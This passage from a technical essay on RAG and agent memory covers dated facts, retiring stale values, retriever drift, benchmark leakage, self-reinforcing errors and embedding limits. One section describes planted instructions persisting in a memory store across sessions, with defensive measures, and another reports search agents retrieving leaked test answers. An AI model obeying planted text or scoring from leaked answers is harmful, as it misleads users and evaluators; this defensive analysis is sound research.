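All these formulas work only if the right passage is among the candidates and has a correct date. Grofsky had to score the whole collection because the newest relevant item was often not among the most similar ones. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes the same limit for its own re-ranker and adds that dates are hard to obtain for documents without formal amendment records. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a re-ranker that considered recency reduced the share of answers overturned by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong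 dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

### Giving facts a period of validity

A document's date records when someone wrote it. What the reader needs to know is whether its content still applies, and a 1990 passage about a birthplace does while last year's price list may not. Ahmed and colleagues separated these two kinds of information in an experiment with 50 reversed recommendations. The model saw the same old document twice, once with a question date when the advice still held and once with a later date. They measured

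gap = share of old answers while the advice was valid − share of old answers afterwards

A perfect reader would have a gap of 1.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

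The large models were nearly perfect once the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, because they then only had to compare two dates. When the prompt gave dates but not this end date, the models had to rely on their weights for when the advice had changed. Ahmed and colleagues found that the parts of the network involved also contribute to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which fits this explanation. Supplying the end date leaves the harder task to whoever maintains the store, who has to find out that a fact has expired and record when.

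A dated knowledge graph records when each fact was true. The triple (company, chief executive, Alice) has a start date and gets an end date when Bo takes over. To answer a question about the present, the system searches only facts with no end date, and for a question about 2022 it searches those whose period includes 2022. The temporal graph tested earlier with documents from 2020 to 2024 works similarly. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes it as a graph with a timestamp on every relation and separate nodes for time periods.

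*VersionRAG* keeps track of the versions of each document and the changes between them. It correctly answered 90% of the questions in a test about document versions, compared with 58% for plain RAG, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Some changes are not stated in any document, so a system can find them only by comparing two versions. For example, a new manual may omit a maintenance step without any mention of the change.

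This approach suits law because statutes have official commencement dates, while most company documents have nothing comparable. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested a system that extracts the relevant date from a legal question and searches only the provisions in force on that date. Removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy. Two ways of searching within the right period performed about equally well, so choosing the period mattered more than the search method.

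### Replacing and deleting

The system can also retire an old value when a new one arrives. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) treats this as a separate stage in an agent's memory, in which the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use. Deleting the old value saves space and prevents it from being retrieved again. But the system can then no longer answer questions about who ran the company in 2022, and it can't undo a mistaken deletion. Marking the old value as retired instead of deleting it avoids both problems.

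*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested such a rule on 130 changes taken from software fixes, such as a setting that goes from one value to another. The system identifies each fact by its subject and relation, and it retires the old value when it receives a new one for the same pair. In the first test, Yadav entered all the old statements and then all the new ones. In the second, Yadav entered the old statements again at the end, as might happen if an agent reopened an outdated file. The table shows the percentage of questions about the current value that each system answered correctly.

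| System | Old, then new | Old, new, then old again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RAG | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Most recent entries first | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Replacement rule | 98.5 | 10.8 |
| Replacement rule that never revives a retired value | not tested | 97.7 |

Replacing old values with new ones worked almost perfectly until the old statements reappeared. The rule then treated each one as a new change and retired the correct value. A stricter rule that never restored retired values solved this problem, but it fails when a change is reversed. If a manufacturer replaces filter F-19 with F-20, then finds a fault and goes back to F-19, a store with the stricter rule would keep recommending F-20.

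A rule that uses only the stored values and the order in which they arrived cannot always tell which value is current. Suppose a store that records which filter a machine needs receives F-19, F-20, F-19. The right answer is F-20 if the last value came from someone rereading an old manual, but F-19 if the manufacturer has gone back to the old filter. A fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem unless it had further information, such as a notice from the manufacturer. The system would also have to check that the notice is genuine, because otherwise any document that claimed to be a correction could override the current value.

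These results come from favourable material. Only 130 of the 707 fixes that Yadav examined (18%) cleanly replaced one value with another, and many of the rest changed how a program behaves. The stricter rule was tested only on the cases that had exposed the fault. Yadav's company also develops its own memory system. The failure is more informative than the high scores because it follows from the rule itself.

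An outdated value in the prompt can lower accuracy even when it is labeled as outdated. The model answered 95.4% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained only the current value, but 84.6% when the prompt said that the value "was A; is now B". The model had only 7 billion weights, and a larger one might do better. Still, a system that stores old values should probably leave them out of the prompt unless the question is about the past.

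When a system writes its own entries, such as summaries, question-and-answer pairs or playbook notes, they can remain in the store after the source document has been changed or removed. In 40 invented cases where a program had changed, a model given only the old summary of the program got every answer wrong, while one given the current program got 97.5% right. A structured store therefore has to record which source each entry came from, so that a change to the source can trigger a check of those entries. Plain RAG has less to maintain because it stores the passages themselves.

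### Retrievers that age

Even when every document is current, encoders that are several years old may embed a new product name or technical term poorly because it was not in their training data. A newer pair of encoders could fix this, but its embeddings would not be comparable with the stored ones, which came from the old pair.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the first number stood for *The Lord of the Rings* and the second for villains. A newly trained encoder may not use the same order. If it puts villains first, it will turn a general question about villains into (5, 0). In the old index, that is the embedding of the passage about Peter Jackson filming in New Zealand. The passage about Darth Vader is at (0, 5), so its similarity to the question is zero. The search fails even though each encoder works properly on its own.

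Changing the passage encoder means embedding the whole store again. Lewis and colleagues avoided this by freezing the passage encoder, but a frozen encoder can't learn how to represent new kinds of text. An operator can postpone re-embedding, but the retriever then slowly gets worse at finding new material.

Continually training a retriever on new documents can make it worse at finding older ones. This risk is clearest in generative retrieval, where a network reads the question and writes out the identifier of a relevant document, such as its title and web address. There is no separate index of embeddings, so the links between questions and documents are stored in the network's weights. In *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026) trained such a network on an initial collection and then on successive batches of new documents. Each round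 made it better at finding the new documents but substantially worse at finding the earlier ones, even when the training used LoRA.

In one test, the network was allowed to output the new identifiers, but its weights were frozen. Retrieval of the old documents then declined only modestly, so most of the loss came from the training rather than from the collection getting harder to search. But the frozen network was poor at finding the new documents, so it did need some training to keep up.

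They first train the network on the new batch as usual, then freeze it and adjust a small share of the rows in an attached memory, a large table of corrections to the network's output. The method chooses rows that the new batch uses often and earlier batches rarely used, and it protects the rows that mattered most before. The network recovered much of its ability to find earlier documents and lost little on the new ones. An ordinary embedding index has the same problem only when someone retrains the encoder.

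## Contamination: leaked answers, accumulated errors and planted text

An outdated passage was correct once, but a store can also hold material that should never have been in it. Researchers call this contamination, and the word covers three problems. Suppose a manufacturer tests the maintenance assistant with the exam it gives new mechanics. If someone has left the answer key in the store, the assistant can score well by copying. The assistant might also misdiagnose a pump, save the diagnosis as a note and repeat the mistake on the next pump. Or an outsider might plant a false bulletin so that the assistant recommends the wrong part.

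Fact-checking the store would catch the wrong diagnosis and perhaps the false bulletin, but not the answer key, because its answers are correct. To measure how much the key helped, the manufacturer has to repeat the exam without it. Accumulated errors show up only over a long run of tasks. The operator has to know where each entry came from to deal with planted text.

### How test answers reach a system

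Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the precautions that fail to stop them.

| Type | What reached the system | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test question itself, during training | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The documents the question came from, during training | Controlling the sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks about, during training | Asking about events after the training cutoff |
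| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern, during training | Changing names and numbers, then retesting |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Blocking sources and reading the logs |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination, in which the test itself leaks into the training data. If the test draws on published manuals, a model trained on those manuals may still have learned the answers.

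Whether earlier access counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. A manual in the store is acceptable when testing whether the assistant can use manuals, but it contaminates a test of whether the assistant can diagnose a fault without one.

Two outside readers checked whether 38 system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and evaluation reports addressed these five types, and no document addressed all five. The readers often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied, so the disclosure rates are rough.

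### Detecting overlap

The usual check looks for word sequences that a test question shares with other text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies it to 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, the first 150 characters went into a web search, which returned five snippets. The check flags a question if

shared 8-word sequences / all 8-word sequences in the question > 0.30

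and the correct answer also appears in the snippets word for word. It flagged 13.8% of the questions.

Rewording easily defeats this kind of check. A 20-word question has 13 sequences of eight words, and replacing its seventh and fourteenth words changes all of them. Reworded items can still help a model a great deal. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which training on reworded items raised a model with 13 billion weights to the level of GPT-4.

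Finding an overlap also doesn't show that it changed the score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination rates from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. Models generally did much better on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

### What RETRO copied

A model with a store can copy test text directly from a retrieved passage, so overlap between the test and the store matters even more for retrieval. Researchers first argued about this over RETRO, whose large store let a model match bigger ones. Its original paper, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), attributes only "a modest fraction" of the gains to leaked test text, partly because retrieval still helped on stretches of text that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the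 retrieved passages.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, suspected that the gains came from those few shared tokens. They rebuilt a small RETRO and gave each token in the test text an overlap score n, the length of the longest run of tokens ending at that token that also appears in a retrieved passage. For example, if the test text is "press takes the F-19 filter", the retrieved passage is "pump takes the F-19 filter", and each word counts as one token, then "press" scores 0, "takes" 1, "the" 2, "F-19" 3 and "filter" 4.

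Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, and almost all of the reduction came from tokens with a score above 0. On tokens with no overlap, retrieval made the predictions slightly worse on balance. At a score of 5, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) replaced RETRO's embedding search with keyword search, which finds more passages with the same words, and the model's predictions improved further.

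The rebuilt model used about 2.5% as much data as the original, so a larger store might have supplied more passages that help without sharing words. Users also often want copying, for example when the answer is a part number. But given these results, lower loss is weak evidence that a system combines new entries with what it already knows, which is the fourth premise.

### Answers found during the test

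A model that can search the web may find the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. (This Han is not the author of the memory survey.) On about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

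The agents were often more accurate on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. A drop of that size on 3% of the questions changes the overall test score by at most half a point, which matters only when two systems are very close.

Blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. When Han and colleagues restricted search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. The newer pages may have included leaked answers as well as legitimately useful information.

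Test makers also put canary strings in their files. These are unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to exclude the files from training data. Some people removed the strings before uploading copies of these tests, and even an intact string does not stop an agent from opening the page.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of leak on six medical tests. The search results may point to a benchmark's page, a page may contain the question without its answer, or a page may contain both. Only the last kind reliably helped. On one test, MedMCQA, the agent they studied most closely found leaked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Its tentative answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. Counting steps with no tentative answer as wrong somewhat exaggerates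 this jump.

They also report that contamination can raise a score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to come from comparing accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) with accuracy on the 77 for which no search result pointed to benchmark material (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions.

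Frequent leaks can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing test, but its score was only slightly higher with search (99%) than without (97%). It may have done so well without search because MedQA or its sources were in its training data. If so, turning off search removes the leak from web pages but not the one from training data.

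Developers now check their own results for such cases. In 2026, Anthropic revised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more answers reached in unintended ways. The check flagged 11 answers from a version with several agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a similar correction, from 74.72% to 74.01%. In that case, Anthropic marked nine more answers wrong without rerunning the questions. If the Opus result is typical, marking all nine wrong probably lowered the score too much.

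Turning off web access doesn't prevent every leak either. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it had accidentally left one task's solution in a file that the agents could read. It also notes that leaks during a test can affect questions written after a model's release, which could not have been in its training data.

### How much the reader already knew

A language model may already know the answer contained in a retrieved passage. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen models, without retrieval, questions that other researchers had written in March 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

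| Model | Knowledge ends | Films | Sports | Fast-changing film facts | Fast-changing sports facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 27.4 |

A RAG system built on the newest model could therefore beat one built on the oldest by a wide margin even if its retrieval were no better. The models also differ in ability, so the cutoff may not explain the whole rise. On LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, the newest model's rating was 84 points higher, which implies that people would prefer its answer about 62% of the time. Lin and colleagues argue that ability improved little because the rating rose by only 6.7%, but percentages of such a rating mean little. The steep rise on fast-changing facts is better evidence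 that the cutoff matters, since general ability should help least with those.

HybridRAG-Bench is designed to reduce this problem. Its pipeline extracts a knowledge graph from recent scientific papers, and a language model writes questions that follow paths through the graph. When newer models come out, researchers can generate a new test from newer papers. The first version has 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, policy and bioinformatics.

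With a direct prompt and no retrieval, seven models answered 20% to 44% of the questions correctly. New papers repeat a lot of older knowledge, and some questions need reasoning more than facts. For example, without retrieval, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 68% of the "what if" questions about artificial intelligence but 16% of the ordinary multi-hop questions. So a test built from new documents still needs a control without retrieval.

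A fair estimate of what the store adds should also use the model's best result without the store as the control. On the artificial intelligence questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 50.4% with plain RAG. This was 23 points higher than its score without the store when prompted directly, but only 15 points higher than when it reasoned step by step.

EvoReasoner was the best system in most of the comparisons, with a top score of 75.9%. The benchmark may have favored it, because the earlier work that introduced EvoReasoner also supplied the tool that built the benchmark's graph. The order of the other systems depended heavily on the reader model. On the questions about artificial intelligence, HippoRAG 2 beat plain RAG 62.4% to 43.7% with DeepSeek V3.2, but lost to it 37.7% to 50.4% with Qwen2.5-72B.

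### A clean test of learning over time

To show that a system learned something from its store, a test should use facts from after the reader's training cutoff, include a run without retrieval, and block pages that contain the test. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed in successive two-month periods before and after each model's cutoff, so a researcher can see whether the model's score drops at the cutoff. This check is more useful than the stated date alone, because developers report their own cutoffs and outsiders can't verify them.

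In this invented example, the manufacturer publishes a new manual after the reader's cutoff and asks the maintenance assistant 100 questions about it.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No store | 12 |
| Store with the older manuals only | 15 |
| Store with the new manual as well | 78 |
| The same store, plus web search | 86 |
| The same, with known copies of the test blocked | 81 |

A single score of 86 would not show where the correct answers came from. The new manual raises the number of correct answers by 63, from 15 to 78. The older manuals add three, which would be forward transfer if the difference held up in a larger test. At least five of the answers found with web search depended on leaked copies.

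If a system saves feedback on a question and is later tested on the same question, its store already holds the leaked answer. GAM-RAG's gains on repeated questions have this weakness. To guard against it, researchers can freeze the store during the final test or use a fresh copy of it for each question.

### Stores that repeat their own mistakes

Many agents save what they did and retrieve it later as an example. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when some of those examples are wrong. They used three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

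| What the agent adds to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that agree with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, although the difference was negligible on network attacks. The strict check in the last row worked best throughout, but it used the test's own answers in place of a human reviewer, so its figures show what very reliable checking could achieve. When a language model was the judge, the driving agent did worse than with its original examples.

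The agents tended to imitate what they retrieved. The more closely a stored task resembled the current one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output. Imitation helps when the stored output is right but spreads the error when it is wrong. To isolate the effect of these errors, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones while retrieving the same examples. The corrected version did better from the start, and its lead grew over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the language model's judgement. With the strict check, the lead shrank and eventually disappeared.

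When the hospital agent saved everything, its store grew from 100 records to 2,411, about 96% of which it had written itself. The original examples remained, but the agent probably retrieved them less often because there were so many newer records. A retriever that ranked machine-written text higher because of its style would make this worse.

Deleting records can help if the judge is good. One rule removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times and the resulting outputs were poor on average. With the strict check, adding this rule raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. A version also based on how often the agent used each record cut the store from 1,012 records to 248 and gave 42.9% accuracy. But when a language model judged the outputs, the first rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because it deleted useful examples.

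### How errors build up

A simple calculation shows why the quality of the check matters so much. Suppose a share e of an agent's outputs is wrong. A check lets through a share a of the wrong outputs and a share b of the right ones. Among the new entries, the share that is wrong is

w = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

With no check, a and b are both 1, and w equals e. Saving a random half of the outputs doesn't change this, because a and b are then both 0.5 and cancel out. A check lowers the share of wrong entries only if it rejects wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

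The table shows the share of the store's entries that are wrong after the agent completes 1,000 tasks. It assumes the store starts with 100 correct entries and the check accepts 25% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones.

| What the agent saves | If 20% of outputs are wrong | If 80% of outputs are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 18% | 73% |
| A random half | 17% | 67% |
| Outputs that pass the check | 6% | 42% |

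A check that works well for a good agent can leave a poor agent's store badly contaminated. Xiong and colleagues' figures for the hospital agent are consistent with this. When it saved everything, at least 83% of its records must have been wrong by the end. With the language model's check, the agent added 1,781 records but got only about 750 tasks right, so at least 55% of the store was wrong. The agent still did much better than with its original 100 examples, perhaps because code that gives a wrong final answer can be mostly right.

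So far the error rate has been fixed, but an agent that imitates its records makes more mistakes as the store gets worse. Suppose

e = 0.10 + 0.6 × w

where w is now the share of the whole store that is wrong. With a clean store, the agent is wrong 10% of the time. If it saves everything, the store eventually has the same share of errors as the outputs, so w = 0.10 + 0.6 × w, which gives w = 0.25. The agent ends up wrong a quarter of the time, having started at a tenth. With the check from the table, the error rate settles at about 12%. If the agent imitated its records more strongly, with 0.9 in place of 0.6, a store without a check would eventually consist almost entirely of errors.

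### Planted text

The calculation assumes that errors are accidental. Someone may also plant an entry, such as a false statement or an instruction meant to change what the assistant does. Xu and colleagues explain, in their critique of retrieval as memory, that hostile text a model reads in one session normally loses its influence when the session ends. But a store is useful for learning because it persists across sessions, so if the system automatically saves untrusted material, the hostile text can return in later sessions, possibly with a different user.

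The operator can reduce the risk before anything enters the store. Each entry should record where it came from, when, and which user or process wrote it. The system can then admit the manufacturer's own documents directly and hold other text until a person or another program has checked it. It can also ignore any instructions in retrieved passages. These checks are imperfect, and their success rate on ordinary mistakes is a poor predictor of how well they catch planted text, because an attacker can write text to look trustworthy. They also slow learning, since a useful note may wait days for approval.

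If a bad entry gets through, the operator can delete it or restore an earlier copy of the store. As with an outdated document, the operator also has to check any notes or tools that the agent wrote from the bad entry. Changing the store doesn't undo repairs that mechanics have already made because of the false bulletin.

A bad item is much harder to remove from the weights than from a text store. Suppose a developer updates a model 1,000 times and later discovers that the material in update 400 was false. The developer can restore the weights saved after update 399, but then has to repeat updates 401 to 1,000. Training the model to give a different answer may leave traces of the old one, as the twenty-fact experiment suggests. With a text store, the operator can search for the false statement, read it and see who wrote it.

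## What happens as the store grows

Even if every entry in a store is current, correct and honest, adding more of them does not always improve the answers. The fifth premise says that performance rises as entries accumulate. Growth raises the share of questions that the store could answer, but it can lower the chance that the retriever finds the right entry, and it adds to the cost. The share of questions that the system answers from the store is roughly

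questions covered × chance of finding the right entry

With invented figures for the maintenance assistant:

| Entries | Questions the store could answer | Right entry found, if it exists | Questions answered from the store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 90% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 65% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 65% | 49% |

The last step increases coverage but lowers the total. A mechanic who asks only about the machines in the first 1,000 entries gets worse results at every step.

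### What larger stores have added

RETRO was the first system to search trillions of tokens. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens and looks up similar chunks in its store. Each result includes the 64 tokens that came next in the source. Extra layers use these results to predict the next chunk. The researchers trained the model with a store of 600 billion tokens, then enlarged the store to 1.75 trillion for the tests without retraining the model. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* reports that retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, and that the gain grew with the store. The gain also grew with the number of retrieved chunks up to about 40, then shrank.

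Those gains were in predicting text, and copying can explain much of them. For question answering, RETRO used a small Wikipedia store. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test a trillion-token store on tasks other than text prediction. Its store, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens. About 83% is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. For each question, the language model received three passages of up to 256 words.

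To simulate stores of different sizes, the researchers searched the full store once, kept a long list of candidates for each question, and deleted candidates at random. Keeping each candidate with a probability of 0.1 gives almost the same results as searching a store a tenth of the size. Building a separate store for every size would have taken too much computation.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The first four rows give accuracy as a percentage, and the last two give perplexity, where lower is better.

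| Test | No retrieval | 2018 Wikipedia only | Full store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| NQ (Google searches) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Predicting web text | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.50 |
| Predicting scientific papers | 7.18 | 7.08 | 6.57 |

On TriviaQA, NQ and MMLU, accuracy kept rising as the store grew. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, this model beat the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 without retrieval on TriviaQA and NQ. But Wikipedia, which makes up no more than about 2% of the store, accounts for the whole gain on NQ and about two-thirds of the gain on TriviaQA. NQ is a special case because its answers come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Even so, adding the right text seems to matter more than adding a lot of it. A store containing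 only physics and mathematics papers slightly lowered the TriviaQA score, to 62.3.

Better text prediction carried over only weakly to questions that need reasoning. Perplexity on web text fell by 14%, while scores on MMLU and MedQA rose by about 3 points each. Pythia, an older family of models, stayed near chance on both exams at every store size, even with 12 billion weights. OLMo, which was trained on more and better text, did improve. Shao and colleagues suggest that the store also lacked suitable textbooks. Much of the improvement in prediction came from shared wording, since it shrank when they removed documents that shared eight consecutive words with the test text. Khandelwal and colleagues also evaluated their nearest-neighbour model by perplexity, so its good scores are weak evidence that the store helps with reasoning.

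These readers are small and old by current standards. A stronger reader already knows more common facts, which leaves less for a store to add. It should also make better use of difficult passages, as the contrast between Pythia and OLMo suggests. I therefore expect a large store to help current models mainly with rare facts and with events after their training. The more recent growth experiments, such as the one with SAG, don't test this because they add only text that is irrelevant to the questions.

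### How the right passage drowns

Adding irrelevant passages to a store can make relevant entries harder to find. In a preliminary experiment, *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) added a million web passages to SciFact, a small collection for checking scientific claims. Recall@10 fell by roughly 20% for a retriever that gives each passage one embedding.

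For a given question, the scores of irrelevant passages roughly follow a bell curve. What matters is how far the right passage stands above them:

G = (average score of right passages − average score of irrelevant ones) / standard deviation of the irrelevant scores

When G is 4, an irrelevant passage has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of outscoring a typical right one. This becomes more likely to happen at least once as the store grows. The table shows how many irrelevant passages should rank above the right one if the scores follow the curve exactly.

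| Irrelevant passages in the store | G = 4 | G = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 317 | 3 |

If the reader receives ten passages, the right one drops out of the ten at around 300,000 entries for a retriever with a G of 4, and at around 35 million for a retriever with a G of 5. A modest improvement in the retriever can make up for a hundredfold growth in the store. Real stores are probably harder to search. New entries in a maintenance store, for example, are mostly about pumps and presses, so they resemble the old entries more than random web pages do.

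*With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that, as a store grows, false matches build up faster with compact embeddings than with sparse methods such as BM25. Sparse methods represent a text by a few active terms from a large vocabulary.

### What an embedding of fixed size cannot return

Some combinations of passages may be impossible to retrieve together, however good the training is. Suppose each embedding has two entries and a length of 1, so every passage is a point on a circle. The passages about the pump, the press, the lathe and the drill lie around it in that order. A question is also a point on the circle, and the two passages closest to it are always neighbours. No question can return the pump and lathe passages as the closest two, even if those are the two machines that take an F-19 filter. Only four of the six possible pairs can be retrieved, and with 46 passages it would be only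 46 of 1,035.

A third dimension solves the problem for four passages, because they can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every pair shares an edge. Larger collections need more dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a lower bound. Take n documents and require that, for every set of k documents, some question scores each member at least 2γ above every other document. All embeddings have length 1. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

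d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where the number of possible sets is n! / (k! × (n − k)!). The proof is a packing argument. Two questions that call for different sets must have embeddings at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points can be that far apart on a sphere in d dimensions.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, the bound gives these minimum dimensions:

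| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 |

Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The bound is also far below the number of dimensions needed in training. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without a language model, they needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents with k = 2, where the bound is 4.

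The table also shows that the size of the store matters less than the number of documents each question needs. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every set of k documents must be retrievable, the best possible γ is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the embeddings have. The number of dimensions needed to get close to this limit grows in proportion to k × log(n/k), so a store can become a thousand times larger without needing much longer embeddings. For k = 100, the best possible γ is about 0.05, so a γ of 0.1 is impossible at any embedding length, and a developer could not meet the figures in the table's last column.

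S and colleagues point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if the right documents only have to score higher than the others, by any amount. But the known construction guarantees only a tiny gap. For 50,000 documents and k = 2, it needs five dimensions, and Bangachev and colleagues' formula gives a guaranteed γ of around 10⁻²⁰, so small that ordinary rounding would erase it.

### The LIMIT test

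Weller and colleagues turned the idea into a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 questions are simple, such as "Who likes quokkas?", and two profiles correctly answer each one. The correct profiles all come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in that group.

Most single-embedding retrievers had less than 20% recall in their first 100 results. Even when the store held only the 46 profiles, the best model had a recall@2 below 60%. The table gives later results from *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026), except for the Qwen3 row, which comes from S and colleagues.

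| Retriever | What it compares | Recall@10 (%) | Recall@100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Words | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One embedding per token | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| SPLADE-v3 | Words, with learned weights and related terms | 57.6 | 81.0 |
| Contriever | One embedding per text | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | One embedding per text | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Contriever with Latent Terms | Learned features, counted like words | 41.4 | 73.0 |

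S and colleagues measured GTE-ModernColBERT at only 39.5% recall@10, so some detail of the set-up must matter a lot.

Scores rose with longer embeddings, but a lack of dimensions may not explain the low scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that the theory does not imply that LIMIT itself needs many dimensions, and Weller and colleagues fitted the 46 profiles into 12 dimensions when they adjusted the embeddings directly. The last row of the table suggests that much of the information needed is lost when the network averages everything into one embedding. Latent Terms uses the same Contriever network but reads its internal state at each token, before the averaging.

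Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied the question encoder in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the passages' embeddings fixed and used the right answers to search for the best possible embedding of each question. These embeddings reached a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while real question encoders rarely passed 50%. On LIMIT, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 encoder learned its training questions perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones. So a suitable embedding usually exists, but the encoder doesn't produce it. The 95% figure is a generous ceiling, because a real encoder doesn't have the right answers in advance. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of training methods could not learn in any reasonable time. It is unknown whether real questions are ever like this.

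Further training on similar questions gave conflicting results. Weller and colleagues raised recall@10 to only 2.8% and concluded that unfamiliar material was not the problem. S and colleagues, using a different model, raised it from 1.2% to 39.7% and concluded that unfamiliar material was the problem. I think the difference lies largely in the training questions. S and colleagues trained on some of LIMIT's own questions and tested on the rest, and the answers to all of them are among the same 46 profiles. A model that only learned to rank those 46 first would get about 22% recall@10 and 100% recall@50, and their model did reach 100% recall@50. Weller and colleagues trained on separate material, so their model could not use this shortcut.

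### Which retrievers escape

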